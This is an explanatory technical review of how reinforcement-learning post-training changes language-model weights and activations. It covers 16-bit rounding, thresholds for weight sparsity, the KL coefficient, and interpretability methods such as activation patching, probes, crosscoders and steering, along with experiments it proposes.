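The frozen weights were bound to match, which accounts for much of that agreement. If 80% of the weights were frozen, a 94% match overall would mean that about 70% of the retrained weights matched. The test shows that training can succeed without updating the other weights, but it doesn't provide a way to pick the right group in advance, since the recorded group came from a finished run.

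### What 16-bit storage hides

Most projects run their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) calculates that rounding removes every update smaller than 1/512 of a weight, and for some weights, updates of up to 1/256.

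In the small matrix, the storable numbers around 0.020 are 0.00012 apart. If the optimizer adds 0.00004 to the 0.020 weight, the result rounds back to 0.020 and the weight looks unchanged. Adding the same amount to the −0.010 weight changes it by a full step, because the storable numbers there are only 0.00006 apart.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change.

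The learning rate explains the difference. The optimizer, Adam, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. The learning rate here was 0.000003. In the Qwen models, the median weight had a size of 0.010 to 0.018, and 1/256 of that is 13 to 23 times the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

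Standard mixed-precision training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, adds each update to it, and rounds only the version that the model runs on. The hidden updates can then build up in the master copy until they cross a rounding boundary. If the code keeps no master copy, each hidden update is lost as soon as the optimizer applies it.

Singh measured the damage from rounding in robot-control models. Without a master copy of the weights, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to 16-bit weights at every check. With one, at most 0.2% of weights stayed unchanged in a step. In one model, the master copy raised the success rate from 89.0% to 97.7%. At a tenth of the learning rate, it raised the success rate from 5.1% to 80.9%. The training loss fell in all of these runs, so it was not a clear sign of the problem.

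Reinforcement learning of language models often uses learning rates as low as the lower of those two, so a PPO run without a master copy of the weights could lose most of its updates. If nearly all the weights are unchanged after a long run, the team should first check which number format the trainable weights had when the code built the optimizer.

### How the threshold makes the answer

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object to using a fixed tolerance such as 0.00001, because it treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other and many 16-bit numbers lie between them. They instead count a weight as unchanged if it changed by at most 0.1%. No two different 16-bit numbers are that close, so only identical values pass this test.

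The table compares the two kinds of count on the same models. Both figures for the first three models come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who repeated their count with a tolerance of 0.00000001. For the last two, the first figure comes from *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and the second from Zhu and colleagues.

| Model and training method | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged by the stricter test |
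|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B for mathematics, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO (a preference method) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B, GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Nearly half the weights in the PPO model had changed, but comparing them with a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 gives a fifth. This method misses changes only in small weights, because the gap between a 16-bit weight larger than about 0.002 and the next possible value is greater than the tolerance. It therefore lowers the count most for models with many small weights, and hardly changes it for DeepSeekMath.

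Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does under the stricter test. Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Part of this difference may be due to learning rates, which are usually higher in SFT.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a much larger threshold and concluded that there is no distinct group of changed weights. The book reports on two models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a 14-billion-parameter model with every weight trainable and a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA. It counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, and no weight in either model moved that far.

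This is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' count. If weights follow a bell curve and have a median size of 0.010 to 0.018, their standard deviation is about 0.015 to 0.027. 1% of that is at least 15 times the tolerance of 0.00001, so a weight can easily count as changed under one rule and unchanged under the other. In the small matrix, 1% of the standard deviation is about 0.0001, and all four weights moved by less. Depending on the threshold, 25%, 50% or 100% of those weights therefore count as unchanged after the same update.

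Verma's figures also show that small changes in the weights can greatly affect performance. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the attention and feed-forward weights had a relative change of only about 0.1%, yet the model's score with step-by-step reasoning on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 46% to 22%.

### Is there a real pattern beneath the rounding?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, most of which disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding also reveals a real bias in where reinforcement learning makes its larger changes.

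Their first evidence comes from five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point with different data and algorithms. When two runs were compared in a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

They then rotated or reordered parts of the matrices in two layers of another model, in a way that left the model's output exactly the same. After training, the overlap with an unaltered run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. The location of the changes therefore depends on how the pretrained model's weights are arranged, and not only on the training data.

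Neither experiment fully separates a bias in the updates from the effect of rounding. Every run from one starting model begins with the same small weights, and rounding hides a small update unless the weight is also small. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Rotating a matrix changes which of its weights are small, so rounding alone could also make the overlap disappear.

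A better argument for a real bias is that their training code kept 32-bit values, so steady updates would have added up. Miahi and Belilovsky used 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. If every step moved a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, it would move by 0.0012, which is at least 17/256 of a typical weight's size. If the steps went randomly up and down, it would move by only about 0.00006, or roughly 1/256 of its size. A typical weight that looks unchanged after such a run has therefore probably received updates that mostly cancelled out. This doesn't mean that the weight had no gradient or played no part.

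### A small change in the weights, a large change in behaviour

In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) used PPO to make GPT-2 write more positive text. The model had already been trained on film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. On held-out prompts, mean sentiment rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Almost all the changed weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values.

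That cosine similarity allows a relative change of up to about 2%, although it can look like no change. This is about twenty times the relative change in Verma's 14-billion-parameter model, so the change in the GPT-2 weights may not have been unusually small. Comparing the two studies by cosine similarity alone would hide this difference.

The researchers also looked for weights connected with negative language. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to find a direction that separates negative from positive text, then searched the feed-forward layers for weight vectors that pointed the same way. One of these vectors made the words "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless" more likely, and these were still its top three words after PPO. The other negative vectors they listed were also almost unchanged.

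PPO had therefore made the model use less negative language without removing what the model had learned about such language. Someone with access to the model's internals could partly reverse the change. The researchers tried adding a reward for altering the negative weights, but found no setting that both removed the information and kept the text fluent.

That experiment followed up earlier work by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), who used DPO to train GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they reported that the weights in every part of the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values, and that the weight vectors that promote toxic words remained. Both experiments used small, old models and a single narrow behaviour, so they don't establish that RLHF always works this way. But they show that behaviour can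 change when the weights barely change, and that a model may still have an old ability after its behaviour changes. Tracing how the behaviour changed requires measuring activations.

### What the weights can show about β

The KL coefficient β restrains the policy's output probabilities, and its effect on the weights is indirect. For a small update Δ, Zhu and colleagues use the approximation

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

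where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Suppose the weights move a total distance of 0.01. In a direction where the sensitivity is 20,000, the KL divergence is ½ × 20,000 × 0.01² = 1 nat. Where the sensitivity is 200, it is 0.01 nats. The same change in the weights can therefore incur very different KL penalties, and a strong penalty does little to limit movement in directions that barely affect answers to the training prompts.

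Adam further weakens the link between β and how far the weights move. A higher β changes the gradient, but Adam largely removes the effect of the gradient's size and keeps its direction. The distance depends heavily on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistently the steps point the same way. For the same reason, sparsity is not a reliable indicator of β. The GRPO comparison of 69.8% with 68.8% suggests this, but it was a single pair of runs.

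Weight measurements are still useful for checking that training worked as intended. They can show whether a layer meant to be frozen stayed fixed, whether rounding erased most of the updates, and which matrices moved most, but not whether quality improved. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence is a better guide to lost skills than the size, sparsity or rank of the weight update.

None of these studies varied β in PPO and measured the weights at each value. A team that has already run a β sweep could do so with little extra work:

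1. Train three random seeds at each of three values of β, such as 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Use the same SFT model, prompts, learning rate and number of steps.
2. Save about ten checkpoints per run from the 32-bit master copy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each takes 28 gigabytes.
3. Calculate the relative change of every matrix from the SFT model. To measure sparsity, round both models to 16 bits and count exact matches.
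4. Record the KL distance of each checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts.
5. Subtract the SFT model from each final checkpoint and calculate the cosine similarity between the updates of different runs.

The number of steps has to match because the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. Wu and colleagues saw this decline in PPO runs of 1- and 4-billion-parameter models, even while accuracy went up and down.

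The seeds matter most in step 5. The paired runs in *WARP* had almost perpendicular updates, and so did the separately trained reasoning models that Wu and colleagues compared, in nearly every layer. Runs with different values of β may therefore produce very different updates just because they were trained separately. There is evidence that β changed the direction of the updates only if updates from different values of β are less alike than updates from different seeds at the same β.

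The most informative plot shows relative change against KL distance, with a separate curve for each β. If the curves coincide, β mainly affects how far the policy moves along a similar path. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, but would not prove it, because different updates can have the same size. If the weights have moved further at a high β than at a low one for the same KL distance, the extra movement has had little effect on answers to the prompts used to measure KL. It may still affect answers to other prompts, so that checkpoint needs testing on a wider set of benchmarks before release.

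## Tracing a changed behaviour inside the model

Activations, the numbers a model computes from its weights while processing a particular text, can show which weight changes matter for a particular answer. Weight differences alone can't, because a policy's weights are the same for every text. Suppose one unit sums 4,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, after multiplying each by a weight, and PPO moves every weight up or down by 0.0001. If every change has the same sign as its input, the unit's output changes by 0.4. If the signs agree only at random, the output typically changes by about 0.006, even though the weights moved equally far. This may partly explain why GPT-2's behaviour could change so much when its weights barely moved.

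For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Both add their results to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A policy starts as a copy of its reference model, so the same place in both models usually has a similar role. Researchers can therefore subtract one model's activations at that place from the other's, or swap them.

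### Reading and swapping activations

The **logit lens** treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, takes the residual stream after one layer, and uses the model's final step to convert it into scores for each possible next word. Repeating this at every layer shows where a preference for one word over another appears. Since each layer adds to the stream, a similar calculation can split the final preference into contributions from individual heads and blocks.

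The lens is less accurate at intermediate layers because they organise information differently from the final layer, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The lens also can't show whether later layers use the information it finds.

**Activation patching** tests for a causal effect:

1. Run both models on the same prompt and save their activations.
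2. Run the original model again, but replace the output of one head or block with the trained model's value.
3. Measure how much of the trained model's behaviour appears.

A convenient score is

(patched − original) / (trained − original)

where each term is the same measure of behaviour. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the full change.

### How PPO turned "good" into "bad" in GPT-2

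Curt Tigges used both methods on a small PPO run in a tutorial for the research group EleutherAI. The original model was a 12-layer GPT-2 that already wrote film reviews. PPO training, with the usual KL penalty, rewarded it for text that a sentiment classifier labelled negative. The training library froze all but the last two layers by default.

Tigges gave both models the prompt "This movie was really". The original model continued with "good" and the trained model with "bad". The logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good" was −0.09 in the original model and 2.02 after PPO, so the odds of "bad" against "good" rose from 0.91 to 7.5.

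Through the logit lens, the two models looked identical until the middle of layer 10 (layers are numbered 0 to 11). The feed-forward block in layer 10 contributed by far the most to the final difference, and layer 11 added little. Attention heads 4 and 9 in layer 10 also behaved differently in the two models, as did several heads in layer 11. But the layer 11 heads take layer 10's output as input, so they could differ even if PPO had not changed them.

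Tigges therefore copied activations from the trained model into the original. A head in layer 11 had the largest effect of any single head, but heads 4 and 9 in layer 10 also mattered. Copying the activations of those two layer 10 heads together made the original model choose "bad".

That result is weaker than it sounds. The original model favoured "good" only slightly, so a shift of just over 0.09, about 4% of the change PPO had made, was enough to put "bad" ahead. The patch did not reproduce the full change.

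The frozen layers also limited where the change could occur. Both models compute identical activations up to the start of layer 10, so neither method could have found a difference earlier. PPO usually trains every layer, in which case the change may be spread much more widely.

The example also covers only one prompt and one pair of words. Tigges suggests trying varied prompts and scoring longer patched answers with the reward model. The forward patch shows whether certain heads can produce the behaviour. A team should also patch from the original model into the policy, to see whether the policy still produces the behaviour without the changes to those heads. The team could study answer length this way by comparing the logit of the end-of-text token with that of the most likely first word of another sentence.

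### Probing for the reward a model has learned

A **linear probe** tests whether a simple formula can recover a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. A researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, fits one weight for each number in the activations, and tests the formula on new texts.

A probe can succeed by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training another on random labels and subtracting its accuracy. If the real probe is right 95% of the time and the control 60%, the difference is 35 points. Even a large difference shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can remove the probe's direction w from each activation h:

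h − (h · w / w · w) × w

If the behaviour changes, the model probably relied on that direction. If it doesn't, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes to estimate the reward that a model had internalised and compared it with the reward used in training. They trained three small models with PPO at β = 0.5 to write positive film reviews. The reward added up ratings from VADER, a list of words that people had scored from −4 to +4, so the correct value for each word was known.

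The researchers selected the five feed-forward layers whose weights had changed most. To make these layers easier to interpret, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as features of which only a few are active at once. They then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They took the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the implicit reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implicit reward for "awful". Finally, they trained a probe to predict these values and compared its predictions with VADER's ratings.

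| Model | Rank correlation with VADER | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76% | 84% |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Only the correlation of 0.093 was statistically significant, and it corresponds to ordering about 55% of word pairs correctly. In GPT-Neo, the probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", which has a VADER rating of 2.7. The errors were larger for words that the trained models seldom wrote, so the models may never have learned those ratings.

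The probe mostly got the signs right, but this is little evidence of what PPO changed, because the probe's training labels already contained the signs and a language model can tell "great" from "awful" without RLHF. The baseline was a probe with random weights. Probing each model before PPO would have shown what the training added.

Marks and colleagues also report that their probes distinguished rewarded from unrewarded text with at least 99.8% accuracy. The probed models had been trained with DPO, and the probes only had to choose between two classes.

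In the PPO models, they also switched off features that GPT-4 had labelled as relevant to the sentiment task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and did not change in GPT-Neo. The models still received most of their reward without those features.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

A probe requires a guess about what has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, avoid this by comparing two models on ordinary web text:

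1. Run both models on 10,000 texts and keep the activations from a middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the averages into words, with the logit lens or a related method that has the model itself describe them.
4. Add a scaled-up average to the trained model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, and read the results. This is called steering.

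The tests covered 33 models, each trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Steering produced text much like the training data, even when the prompt was about something else. An AI agent with these results and up to five queries to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 queries.

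The method probably does not carry over to RLHF on broad data. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training also weakened the traces, even at one part to ten. With equal parts, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject.

This is likely because, when every training text has the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. To test this, the researchers took the average difference between the two models' activations and, along that direction only, replaced the trained model's values with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the training data but improved on ordinary text in two of three models. RLHF prompts vary much more, so there is less reason for a constant bias to develop. The study did not test PPO separately, and a run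 with one narrow aim, such as producing negative film reviews, might still leave a readable trace.

### Dictionaries shared by two models

A **crosscoder** searches for changed features without labels. It takes both models' activations at the same token, encodes them as one list of features, and sets all but the strongest few to zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list, using a separate direction for each feature in each model. Training adjusts these directions to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible.

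The size of a feature's direction in each model shows where the feature matters:

policy's share = size in policy / (size in policy + size in reference model)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. If the size is 1.8 in the policy and 0.2 in the other model, the share is 0.9, and the feature is almost exclusive to the policy.

A crosscoder can make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to one, and some older methods of limiting the number of active features encourage this error. It can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a rare, small change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so common features take up the few active slots.

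Their version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ. The other 20%, which describe what the models share, can't be used to predict the difference. To make small changes easier to detect, both models also read answers written by each of them.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on 10 narrowly trained models. They counted a test as a success only if a feature clearly matched the training, judging by the texts that activated it most and the effect of steering with it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10, while an earlier crosscoder that also set aside shared features succeeded on six. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every share was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. That is an easy test, though. Comparing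 two PPO runs that differ only in their random seed would show how many apparent changes are unrelated to the reward.

Finding a feature in the policy does not prove that training created it. In the cake-baking test, Kassem and colleagues steered the original model with the feature they had found, and it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim it otherwise rejected. The original model could therefore already respond to that direction, and training may only have made the direction more active.

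Barez and colleagues describe a stricter way to attribute features to fine-tuning. Researchers train a dictionary on the original model, then continue training it in three stages:

1. The original model reads the fine-tuning data.
2. The fine-tuned model reads ordinary data.
3. The fine-tuned model reads the fine-tuning data.

Only features that appear in the last stage and no earlier one are likely to come from the fine-tuning. PPO has no fixed set of training answers, so the policy's own answers could serve as the fine-tuning data.

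Even then, training may have rotated an old feature's direction, and current dictionaries can't be used to distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The survey therefore treats every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

### Testing for a direction that controls length

PPO often makes answers longer, which raises the question of whether the policy has acquired an internal direction for length. Models already have something like this direction before PPO. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that activations on the prompt contain information about how long the answer will be. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) derives a direction from instructions such as "Provide a long answer", and adding more of it to the activations makes answers longer.

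Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict answer length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On school mathematics problems, a probe at the end of the prompt was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length and 51 for a formula based on the prompt's words and length. Another probe predicted how many tokens remained as the model wrote. Steering along this probe's direction in layer 24 shortened the mean answer from 227 tokens to 155 or lengthened it to 283.

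However, they chose that layer after seeing the results, and at layer 8, pushing toward longer answers made the answers shorter. They also did not try random directions, so some of the effect may not be specific to the direction they found.

Finding a length direction after PPO therefore isn't enough. The test has to show that PPO changed the direction, or how far the policy's activations lie along it, and that this change makes answers longer. A team could proceed as follows:

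1. Choose a few thousand prompts that do not ask for a particular length. Sample several answers to each from the SFT model and the policy, with a high token limit.
2. Train a probe on the SFT model to predict the average answer length from activations at the end of the prompt. Compare it on new prompts with a probe trained on shuffled lengths and a formula that uses only the prompt's words and length.
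3. Apply this probe unchanged to the policy, then train a new probe on the policy.
4. Run both models on the same texts and measure how far the policy has moved along the SFT probe's direction. Subtract that shift while the policy writes, and add it while the SFT model writes.
5. Repeat step 4 with other directions and the same size of shift. Minder and colleagues found that purely random directions have very little effect, so the difference between activations at two random places in ordinary text is a fairer control.
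6. Repeat the whole test with several PPO seeds, and with policies trained on a reward that has no length bias.

If the SFT probe still works on the policy and predicts longer answers, PPO has probably moved the policy along an existing direction. If only the new probe works, the team should steer the SFT model with the new direction. If steering also lengthens the SFT model's answers, the model could already respond to that direction before PPO, so PPO may not have created it.

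Suppose the SFT model's answers average 100 tokens and the policy's average 230, and subtracting the shift brings the policy's average down to 165. The shift accounts for half the growth if the control directions have much less effect and the answers remain coherent. The team should also check individual prompts, because Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering can have the intended effect on average but often the opposite effect on single examples.

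No published study seems to have run this test on a policy trained with PPO and a learned reward model. The closest is *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training it to obey length instructions. The full method used GRPO with a reward for matching the requested length, and also taught the model to count the words in its own answers. After training with the full method, a probe at the first token of the answer predicted the final length better than it did in the original model or in one trained with GRPO alone.

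This may not mean that the model had acquired a new direction. The prompts stated a target length, and the trained model followed these targets more closely, so a probe that only read the target from the prompt would also have become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues probed only 100 prompts and did not steer the model, so their experiment does not show whether the model used the information to decide when to stop.
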